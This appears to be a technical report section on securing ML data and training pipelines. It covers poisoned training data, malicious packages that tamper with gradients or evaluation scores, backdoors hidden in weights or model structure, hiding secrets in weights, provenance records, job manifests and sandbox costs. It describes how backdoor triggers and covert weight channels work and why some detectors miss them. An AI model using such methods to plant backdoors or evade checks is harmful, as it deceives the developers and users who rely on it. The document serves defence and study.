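| Documents read | Chance of a find if reviewers recognise every bad one | If they recognise half | If they recognise one in ten |
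|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22% | 12% | 2% |
| 120,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 92% |

The gibberish in the documents that Souly and colleagues used is easy to notice. Hu and colleagues got their best results with ordinary prose, such as a software engineer's note saying that a certain folder now triggers a certain command. Sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command would be easier to notice and worked far less well (3.2%, compared with 92.7% for prose, with the file-path trigger).

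The small numbers in these experiments also make automatic filters less useful. A filter that removes 99% of 500,000 bad documents still leaves 5,000.

### Repeating the enrich job with different software

A team can make much better use of its reviewers by running the enrich job twice with *independently sourced components*, which come from different maintainers and share as little code as possible. The second run uses the same documents and classifier but a different parser, in a container image that the team built separately. A program then lists the documents whose scores differ by more than rounding error.

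Untampered parsers will sometimes disagree, for example about whether a page's menu belongs to its text. If that happens for 0.1% of documents, the list contains 10,000 harmless disagreements plus the attacker's 250 documents. Reviewers who read 120 randomly chosen entries have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the attacker's, and they read a thousandth of what a random sample of the full dataset would require. Their task is also easier, because they can compare two scores for each document and judge which one makes sense. The 0.1% is an assumption, and a real team would have to measure its own rate.

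Running the job a second time doubles its cost. A team mainly worried about promoted documents can save money by repeating the job only on documents the filter kept. The team should also sometimes repeat the job with a different classifier, in case the classifier is the malicious component. Two classifiers will disagree more often than two parsers, so people will have more disagreements to review.

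The method fails if the same malicious package is in both runs. Two parsers from different maintainers may use the same decompression library and run under the same copy of Python. If someone had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 in both images, its startup file would have run in both jobs. Code like that could write identical false labels in both runs, and the agreement would give the team unjustified confidence in them. Comparing the lockfiles of the two images shows which packages they share, but the repeated run does not test whether those packages are safe.

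Comparing two classifiers' scores also doesn't detect poisoned documents that are well written. If an attacker publishes such documents on the web, both classifiers will rate them highly even if neither has been tampered with, so the attacker doesn't need to compromise the pipeline.

### Tampering inside a training job

At each step, a training job calculates the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. It then calculates the *gradient*, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and changes the weights accordingly. A malicious package in the job can interfere at any of these points. For example, it can add a term to the loss that rewards the model for obeying a trigger, so the model learns a backdoor even though the dataset is clean.

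Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a program that runs and trains models. Chip makers use the same kind of extension to support their hardware, so an extension that reads and changes gradients is not suspicious in itself. One of the attacks makes a single poisoned image as effective as a large number of them:

1. The attacker adds one image to the training data. It has a visible trigger, a false label and a faint pattern that looks like noise.
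2. During training, the extension compares every image with the pattern and so recognises the poisoned one. It removes the pattern, so that the model learns only the visible trigger.
3. The extension puts the image into 200 later batches and makes its effect on the weights five times as strong.

With the extension, a white square used as the trigger worked on 97.2% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and on 92.9% from the larger ImageNet. A single poisoned image had almost no effect without the extension. The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 100%, which is higher than its table shows for a single image.

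The paper's explanation also seems to overstate one image's share of the training set tenfold. It gives the share as 0.02%, rising to an effective 20% with the extension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002%, and multiplying by 1,000 gives 2%. The measured success rates don't depend on this calculation, but the attack may work for a somewhat different reason than the paper gives.

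A separate attack leaked the team's training settings (such as the learning rate), which can take weeks of GPU time to find. The extension encoded them in 14 bits and spread each bit across 1,024 of the model's weights. The researchers recovered every bit in all 57 runs, with almost no change in the models' quality. In another version, they trained the model to answer certain harmless-looking questions with code words, and recovered all the settings by asking nine questions.

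A manifest would have blocked almost none of this. The extension opened no connections and wrote no undeclared files. The researchers avoided both because network limits and host monitoring would catch them. The settings left the system inside the finished model, where an attacker could read them once the team published the model's weights or let the public query it. Reviewers of the manifest might have kept the extension out of the image if the job didn't need it, but people install such extensions because they promise faster training.

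Separate jobs would have helped slightly if the last training job had used a different image without the extension. Further clean training eventually weakens the code words, but the extension can restore them if it is still present in that job. Even so, the code words were fully intact after five more passes through clean data and only began to fade at ten. The bits hidden in the weights survived 200 passes.

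Rahaman and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving each extension its own access rules and repeating selected training steps on independent software. They tested a detector that looked for unusual timing and activity in the model's layers, but it did no better than chance. Five malware scanners also missed the extension, which the researchers attribute to a lack of rules for this kind of attack.

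#### Random numbers and model structure

Training jobs use random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the documents, so a package that controls those numbers has some influence over the result. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a related attack on image generators, carried out when a finished model was used rather than during training. These generators turn random noise into a picture step by step. The researchers replaced the function that supplies the noise with one that always returned noise of the attacker's choice.

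When the user typed the prompt the attacker had expected, three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's picture exactly, in 100 trials for each condition. With other prompts, similarity to the attacker's picture was 0.22 to 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the noise was truly random. The user's prompt therefore still determined most of the picture, although according to the abstract the attack works independently of the prompt.

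A manifest would not have stopped this attack either, since the job needs noise and has permission to write pictures. You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable, but a simple test should expose the version they built. If an operator enters the same prompt twice without fixing the random seed and gets identical pictures, something is wrong with the noise. A more careful attacker could use the chosen noise only when the expected prompt appears.

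As a remedy, the researchers took the noise from a quantum device and passed it straight to the model, and the similarity returned to normal levels. They acknowledge that an operating system's source of randomness would also defeat fixed noise, at much lower cost. Neither remedy removes the malicious package, which could overwrite the noise after it arrives.

Training teams usually want repeatable random numbers. A trusted process outside the job could shuffle the documents using a seed in the manifest and pass them to the job in that order. A package in the job could then no longer choose the order in which the documents arrive, though it could still ignore some of them.

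Attackers can also alter a model's structure by adding a hidden branch that takes over when a trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers reset every weight and retrained the model on clean data. The success rate of a backdoor stored in the weights fell below 2%. In the same study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added branch.

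To remove this kind of backdoor, a team has to rebuild the model's structure from source code it trusts, then check that the compiler or export software hasn't added anything to the model.

### Why repeated training runs are hard to compare

Rerunning a job to check its result works best when untampered runs give exactly the same output. GPU training runs usually don't, because the order of addition varies, as in the enrich job, and affects the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. In training, even tiny differences change the weights, which changes the next step, and after thousands of steps two untampered runs have noticeably different models.

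Machine-learning frameworks have settings that force numbers to be added in a fixed order, which usually slows the run. Even with these settings, the results match exactly only if both runs use the same type of GPU and the same software versions. But a check for malicious packages needs different software in the second run, and different software adds numbers in a different order, so exact comparison can't be used to detect a malicious package.

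A looser comparison allows for small differences. The team starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of training with independent software and checks that the resulting weights are close to those in the next checkpoint. Rahaman and colleagues note that the allowance for ordinary rounding differences may also hide an attack. When their extension hid the training settings, it changed each weight by no more than half a millionth, which a loose comparison would probably miss. Replaying a poisoned image 200 times should change the weights more.

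The team also has to repeat a stretch in which tampering occurred. The train job described earlier saves a checkpoint every two hours for 21 days, which makes 252 stretches. Repeating 25 of them, chosen at random, takes about 10% of the compute of the full training run. The chance of repeating at least one affected stretch is about 96% if the tampering affected 30 stretches, and about 10% if it affected only one.

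This method is most useful against tampering that has to continue for a long time. It is unproven, and a team would have to measure how far untampered runs diverge in two hours.

### False evaluation scores

A malicious package in the evaluate job can report that a model passed tests it failed. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and the program that compares outputs with the secret answers marks 20 wrong outputs as correct. The score file looks normal, but the model's score rises by two percentage points, which could be enough to win a comparison or get past a safety threshold.

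This is much easier to check than poisoning, because every task has a correct answer. The team keeps the outputs that the model's submissions produced and marks them again with a second program, written by a different author. Comparing outputs with answers needs little compute and no GPU, so the second program can mark all 1,000 tasks. The two sets of marks should agree exactly.

If no second program is available, people can mark a sample by hand. With 20 false marks among 1,000 tasks, a random sample of 100 includes at least one about 88% of the time.

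Rescoring doesn't help if the malicious package is in the harness or the model server, because the saved outputs may have been tampered with too. The harness could query the model several times and keep the best reply, or add hints to the instructions. To check for this, the team can repeat the whole evaluation with a different harness. But model outputs are partly random, so two runs without tampering on 1,000 tasks could easily differ by a percentage point or two, and a small amount of tampering would be hard to detect. A log of the messages the harness sent to the model would help, but only if a trusted process outside the harness records it.

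Some tests depend on opinion, such as whether an answer is polite or dangerous, and many teams use another model as the judge. Two honest judges will disagree on some answers, but the team can check the judge by mixing in examples that people have already marked, disguised so that a malicious judge can't recognise them and behave well only on those.

A model can contain a backdoor even if its reported test scores are accurate. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so tests without the trigger did not reveal the backdoor.

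### Tracing bad outputs and undoing the damage

Since these checks will miss some tampering, a team also needs a way to recover when it learns about a bad component later. Signed provenance records make this possible. Suppose the maintainers of the parser announce on 20 October that their releases from 5 to 9 October were malicious. With a record for every job, the team can respond as follows:

1. It searches the records for jobs that used those releases and finds five enrich jobs, each with one label file.
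2. It searches for jobs that read those files and finds a filter job, which produced the October training set.
3. It finds the training run that used this set, the run's checkpoints, and every evaluation and report based on them.
4. It withdraws all of these, then repeats the enrich and filter jobs with a clean parser.

The team can then compare the old training set with the new one. The malicious parser may have promoted the documents that appear only in the old set, and those documents could reveal what the attacker wanted.

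Rolling back a label file is quick, since each enrich job takes at most three hours. Rolling back a model may take much longer. If the run used the bad training set from the first step, none of its checkpoints are clean, and starting over means repeating up to 21 days of training on 64 machines. The team could instead continue from the latest checkpoint with clean data, but Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor could survive this. If the team has already published the weights, it can warn people but can't recall the copies.

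The records are useful only if the job can't forge them. The trusted collector should therefore write each record and sign it with a key that no job can read.

#### SLSA and hardware-bound records

The SLSA build-security standard sets similar requirements for software. Build Level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach. A package that meets Level 3 came from the build service named in its record, but its source code or a tool used in the build may still have been malicious. The worm that infected TanStack's packages could therefore produce valid Level 3 records.

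*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adds that SLSA mostly doesn't cover where a model's data came from or how the software behaves when it runs. A team can still apply SLSA's signing rules to data and training jobs.

A *hardware-bound record* also protects against whoever runs the machine. The processor starts the job in a protected virtual machine, computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. A dishonest administrator then can't run different software and claim it was the approved image. But the record doesn't reveal a malicious parser inside the approved image, because the chip hashes and signs the image without checking whether its contents are safe.

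In 2025, researchers at Intel built Atlas, a prototype that combines signed records of data and models with protected hardware and a log that exposes later changes. They tried it on two example pipelines. These trials are evidence that teams can produce such records for machine learning, but not that the records would expose a bad package in an approved image.

#### A gate before release

Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks every model, dataset and package before it enters a trusted environment. The supplier provides signed statements about how it made the item and what the item needs. The gate verifies the signatures, rejects file formats that can execute code, scans for known malware and then allows, quarantines or blocks the item. In their example, a team downloads a model in an unsafe format with no signature. The gate quarantines it, with instructions to convert the file or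 obtain a signed version.

One of the supplier's statements lists the network, file and GPU access that the item needs. A team could compare this list with its own manifest and investigate any difference before the job runs.

The gate is still a plan, with no published test results. Its designers intend to try it on a copy of the attack that used a fake torchtriton package, on malicious files from Hugging Face and on models with known backdoors, and to measure delays and false alarms. They plan to count an attack step as covered if any of the gate's rules flags it. This could make the gate look better than it is, because a rule might flag a backdoored model for a missing signature without detecting the backdoor. An attacker who can sign releases would not trigger that rule. LiteLLM 1.107.0 carried a valid signature, so the gate would have had to rely on its malware scan.

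Tan and colleagues concede that static checks can't reliably detect subtle backdoors. They are more confident that the gate's records would make investigations faster.

For training data, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into a model. Its main concern is an attacker who secretly adds data to make a very capable future model loyal to one person. With a complete record, a company could filter the data before training and search it again if a later audit found something odd. The piece is a rough research note. Its author suspects that leading AI companies don't yet keep such records, and thinks they may need to start building the systems well before the danger arrives.

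## Engineering costs and partial adoption

Teams that adopt manifests must find out what each job uses and then keep the manifests up to date, which takes engineers' time. Some jobs also run more slowly, and researchers have to wait for things they could previously download themselves.

### Finding out what a job uses

Engineers rarely know everything that an existing job reads. They can find out directly by running the job in a sandbox with a draft manifest, seeing what fails and adding what is missing. Each attempt lasts until the job fails. The enrich job would fail within seconds without its classifier, but a train job that needs an undeclared file only when it resumes from a checkpoint might run for days on 64 machines before failing. Testing a short version that trains for a few steps, saves a checkpoint and restarts from it takes less time and compute.

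Coding agents can draft a program's package list, but not reliably. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had three agents write 300 programs and list the packages each one needed. Only 68.3% of the programs ran on a clean machine with just the listed packages installed. Ordinary bugs caused most of the failures, and missing packages caused a minority. Debugging took about 15 minutes per failed program, or about 24 hours for all 95.

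According to the paper, programs typically declared three packages but used 37 when they ran. A lockfile records the indirect dependencies, which makes this gap less of a problem for a manifest.

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) found that agents leave out required packages and also list packages the program doesn't need. The unneeded packages are worse for security because they add outside code without causing an error.

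Machine-learning programs are harder still because some of their requirements show up only on a GPU. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 44 research projects and machines with no machine-learning software. On the hardest check, running a project on several GPUs, the best agent succeeded 37.5% of the time. One common fault was a copy of PyTorch built for the wrong version of NVIDIA's software, which fails only when the program starts using the GPU. Engineers therefore can't complete a training manifest just by reading the code.

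VirtusLab points out that a build can pass in Bazel's sandbox and still depend on something undeclared. It recommends checking which sandbox ran before changing the manifest. Running the job without a sandbox can help locate the problem, but the job shouldn't keep running that way.

Declaring every dependency can take years in a very large organisation. According to Bazel's documentation, a program at Google could once use a library it hadn't declared if one of its other dependencies had declared it. Removing a dependency could then break someone else's program, so dependencies accumulated and slowed the builds. Google changed Bazel to reject undeclared direct dependencies, and updating millions of build targets took several years. A small team might need a few weeks for eleven job manifests.

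### How manifests decay

Manifests tend to become more permissive over time, because a missing permission breaks a job and an unneeded one causes no error. Suppose the enrich job fails because a colleague has replaced the classifier. The engineer on call isn't sure which file the job needs, so they replace the classifier's line with `models/*`, a wildcard that allows the whole folder. The job works again, so nobody has an urgent reason to narrow the rule, but a hostile parser can now read every model in the folder.

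Google had a similar problem with build files. Sodhani's *Searching for Build Debt* summarises a 2012 paper in which Google engineers found that people maintained these files by hand and the listed dependencies fell out of date. In extreme cases, nobody had built a target for months. An abandoned job manifest is riskier than an abandoned build file if it still grants access to data.

Some teams give up on declaring dependencies this way. *The Cost of Downgrading Build Systems* (Ranjan, Alfadel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11.62% of projects that adopted Bazel later returned to simpler tools. Common reasons were maintenance and difficulty bringing in new contributors. Kubernetes stopped using Bazel in 2021 after more than four years.

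Ranjan and colleagues rebuilt old versions of Kubernetes with both tools. Bazel took 23% to 39% less time for full builds and up to 75% less for incremental builds, which redo only the parts that a change affects. It also used much more memory. Bazel was faster mainly because it divides the work into small steps with declared dependencies, so it can run independent steps at the same time. Its incremental builds cost up to 76% less, so leaving Bazel could make those builds about four times as expensive. The paper's abstract understates this as an increase of up to 76%. Declaring inputs can therefore save machine time, but Kubernetes maintainers still preferred the simpler tool.

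#### Manifests learned from observed runs

A tool can save engineers work by recording what a job does for a few weeks and writing a manifest that allows only that. But if the job's parser is already malicious during the recording, the manifest will allow it to connect to the attacker's server. Reviewers should read a recorded manifest as carefully as a handwritten one, and the job shouldn't have access to real secrets while it is being recorded.

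Recording also misses things that a job does rarely. If a job uses a certain file in one run out of 100, 30 daily recordings have a 74% chance (0.99^30) of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing the file used would take about 300 runs. If the manifest omits the file, the job may fail at a bad time, since code that rarely runs often handles emergencies such as a damaged checkpoint.

#### Templates, expiry dates and trial periods

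Templates reduce the number of decisions people have to make. A team might have one template for offline parsers and another for training runs, so that reviewers only need to check what a particular job adds. However, an overly permissive template gives every job that uses it the same unneeded access.

Expiry dates force somebody to look at exceptions again. The `models/*` rule could lapse after a week, for example. But if renewal takes one click, people will renew without thinking, and if a lapsed permission stops a long training run, they will demand later expiry dates. A list of permissions that a job hasn't used for 90 days gives reviewers something more specific to check, although it will include a few that the job needs in emergencies.

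A team can also try out a manifest by allowing the requests it would deny and logging them. This reveals missing entries without breaking anything, but the manifest offers no protection during the trial, and an attacker's requests may be hard to spot among hundreds of harmless ones. The trial needs a fixed end date, or it may never end. The team can skip the trial for jobs that obviously don't need a network, such as enrich, and block their network access immediately.

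Making manifest errors easy to fix can weaken review. When Bazel rejects an undeclared dependency, its error message includes a command that adds the missing line. In a security manifest, a similar command would make it easier for an attacker to gain access through a package designed to crash, so a second person should still approve the change.

### Slower jobs

A sandbox that takes 2 seconds to start would make a 30-second data task 6.7% longer, but even a 60-second start would lengthen a 20-day training run by only about 0.003%. A 5% slowdown throughout that run would add a full day, which is 1,440 times the 60-second startup delay.

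#### Short tasks

Sandbox start-up time matters most in *reinforcement learning*, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. A model learning to program this way may need a new sandbox for each of millions of attempts.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) compared containers, hosted sandboxes and cloud virtual machines. The slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest for a trivial task, but the gap fell to about 1.9 times for a heavier task that included downloading a code repository and running its tests.

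Researchers at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, calculate that one extra second to start each attempt adds 278 hours of machine time per million attempts. An extra tenth of a second on each of 150 commands per attempt adds 4,167 hours, so slow commands can add more time than slow starts. The results depend on each provider's settings.

Teams can save start-up time by giving up some isolation. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a system that prepared programming tasks in 23.62 seconds on average, about a quarter of the time containers took. It was faster partly because it didn't set up separate namespaces and control groups for each task.

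Reusing containers saves time. In *Reuse or Reload*, a benchmark from Union.ai, a small language model answered 500 maths questions in 404 seconds with reused containers and 1,665 seconds with a new container for every 50 questions. The two runs used different platforms, so the containers may not explain the whole difference. But reuse lets malicious code survive from one batch to the next.

Starting sandboxes in advance avoids the startup delay but ties up machines. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that has created millions of sandboxes for reinforcement learning, reports that doing this shortened the wait for grading but reserved more processor time. The tests did not establish a lasting increase in training speed.

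#### Long runs

During a long run, storage and network speed usually matter more than the sandbox's startup time. Suppose the GPUs use 2 GB of data per second. If storage can deliver 10 GB per second, a sandbox that cuts this by 30% won't delay the run. If storage can deliver only 2.2 GB per second, the same cut leaves 1.54 GB per second, and the run takes about 30% longer.

In *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added about 20% to 40% to the time needed to read files in sequence and 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection. The test used healthcare agents that spent most of their time waiting for a language model, so the slower reads made little difference. They could matter much more to a job that reads a large dataset from disk. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no overhead for ordinary memory access once the memory is set up, and gVisor's developers say the effect on jobs limited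 by GPU speed is negligible.

The overhead of virtual machines varies. In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) trained three models on up to eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs, with and without a virtual machine that had direct access to the GPUs. The virtual machine made training 13% slower on average. The largest slowdown was 37%, for an image model on eight GPUs, because that job does a lot of image preparation on the CPUs. Adding GPUs speeds up training but not the preparation, so delays in preparation make up a larger share of the total time.

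V100s are old cards, and the researchers expect a larger gap on newer ones. dstack, whose software runs GPU jobs, found almost no difference on a single AMD MI300X. These results don't necessarily conflict, since one card needs less CPU support than eight do. Teams can avoid some of the delay by preparing the data in an earlier job. Both tests used a single machine, so a team planning a larger run should first measure the connections between machines.

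#### Confidential computing is a separate cost

A manifest works without *confidential computing*, which encrypts a job's memory and its traffic to the GPU so that the machine's operator can't read them. A sandboxing budget should therefore include it only if the team also needs that protection.

Published costs for confidential computing differ enormously. Early measurements come from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) and from Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. Newer ones come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

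| Source | Date | Workload | Result with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* | January 2025 | Training on four GPUs | About 8.7 times as long on average; about 3 times after tuning |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | May 2025 | Running several models in turn on one H100 | Throughput was 45–70% higher without it |
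| Asad and Grunseid | June 2026 | Training on eight B200s | Cost of 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | June 2026 | Fine-tuning on eight H200s or B300s | 18–32% less throughput |

Both 2026 tests come from companies in the confidential-computing business. In both, calculations on the GPU took almost no extra time, and the delay came from moving data and commands across protected links. With 18% to 32% less throughput, a 20-day run would take about 24 to 29 days. Neither test covered training across several machines.

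#### Programs that stop working

A sandbox can also change how a program behaves. gVisor uses its own version of Linux's system calls, and programs can fail where that version is incomplete. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compares results on 74,379 programming tasks with and without gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% without gVisor and 85.18% with it, rising to 86.91% after engineers fixed the problems they found. One bug had made a terminal program use almost an entire processor core while idle.

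These failures are especially harmful in reinforcement learning, where the model may be penalised for correct work. But gVisor isn't always the cause. An Android test that often failed under gVisor also failed in five of seven runs without it, so engineers should rerun a failing task outside the sandbox before attributing the failure to gVisor.

Tencent's engineers consider gVisor ready for production and run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers started with gVisor alone, but a growing number of complicated tasks ran into missing features and subtle bugs. They moved those tasks to Kata Containers, which runs each one in a small virtual machine that behaves more like ordinary Linux.

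### Fast experiments and strict production runs

It is hard to measure how much manifests slow research. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), states that many measures for securing AI development impose "significant productivity taxes". This is a judgement, but a team can roughly estimate the time it would lose. If 20 researchers each request two new inputs a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewers spend over three hours a day on requests. The researchers lose more time if they can't do other work while they wait.

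Researchers have a good case for looser rules. They often try a dataset or package just to find out whether it is useful, and they never use many of them again. If reviews are slow, some researchers will work on their laptops instead, where malware may be able to steal more.

New packages often run in experiments first, and those experiments may use the same weights and private data as production. When they do, stealing the weights from an experiment does as much harm as stealing them from production, even if the experiment fails.

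The best compromise is probably to restrict what researchers send out while letting them bring in most of what they want. They could run any package from the company's mirror and read most research datasets without approval. Their jobs would have no outside connection, no shared credentials and no permission to write to anything that production jobs read. Jobs that use the most valuable weights would still need a declared manifest.

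A malicious package in such an experiment could read a lot of data but would have few ways to send it out. It could still spread to other experiments through shared research folders, so each researcher or project needs a separate writable folder.

Before using an experiment's result in production, the team should rerun the experiment under a strict manifest. This is easy for a filter that takes an hour but expensive for three weeks of training, so any run that might lead to a release should use a strict manifest from the start.

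### Which controls to adopt first

For a team that starts with a shared storage key and an open network, these are rough estimates for the pipeline of eleven jobs:

| Step | Likely effort | What a hostile parser loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace shared credentials with narrow ones for each job | Days to weeks | Access to other jobs' data, the cluster and outside accounts | Send out the documents it reads |
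| Close egress | Weeks | Its way to send data out and receive commands | Read unneeded files in its permitted folders |
| Stage inputs and pin them by hash | Weeks to months | Access to unneeded files, and the chance to change through an unreviewed update | Write false labels |

This order usually makes sense because credentials let an attacker do the most damage, and replacing them doesn't require a list of every package and file. The team does need to list the folders each job uses, and that list gives it a first draft of the manifests.

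A team could also reasonably close egress first, because one firewall rule can cover many jobs, including those with secrets that everyone has forgotten. Most of the malware in the recorded package attacks also needed an outside connection to send out what it stole. But jobs that download packages when they start would fail immediately, and hostile code could still use a shared key to overwrite data inside the company. The team should immediately close the connection for any job that clearly doesn't need the internet.

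Starting with hermetic inputs makes sense mainly for a team that wants reproducible results. Hermetic inputs take the most work, and they don't stop a malicious package already in the image from using the shared key. Pinning package versions is an exception, since a lockfile takes little effort and keeps out many malicious releases.

The team should replace shared credentials in every job before it perfects the manifest of any one job. If ten of the eleven jobs have strict manifests but all eleven share an image, a malicious package in that image can still steal the shared key from the unprotected job. The team can introduce the other controls job by job, starting with installation and parsing, which handle a lot of untrusted material and need little access.

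### What institutions and developers recommend

Banerjee and Aarne recommend limits on who can change datasets, storage that prevents overwriting, approval by several people and a log of every change. These measures would complement manifests, but they mostly control people and stored data, not what a program can access while it runs. The report includes sandboxing among its methods for controlling AI systems in deployment, but its four approaches to protecting AI systems do not include restricting each data or training job to declared inputs. They also ask the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary security guidance for the whole development process, which could include such a rule.

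RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, sets out five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. Tampering with models or training data is outside the report's scope. RAND argues that most uses of model weights don't require the ability to read them freely, so companies can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. This is close to the reasoning behind manifests, but RAND applies it to one very valuable asset and doesn't call for a manifest for every job.

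OpenAI has rules for classes of jobs and Google gives advice on provenance, but neither calls for a manifest for each job. Amazon's network isolation comes closest, but it is optional. Tencent uses sandboxes for reinforcement learning, and Beam's developers also use them for evaluations and synthetic data. Those sandboxes confine the code that models run during a task, but not the surrounding data and training programs.
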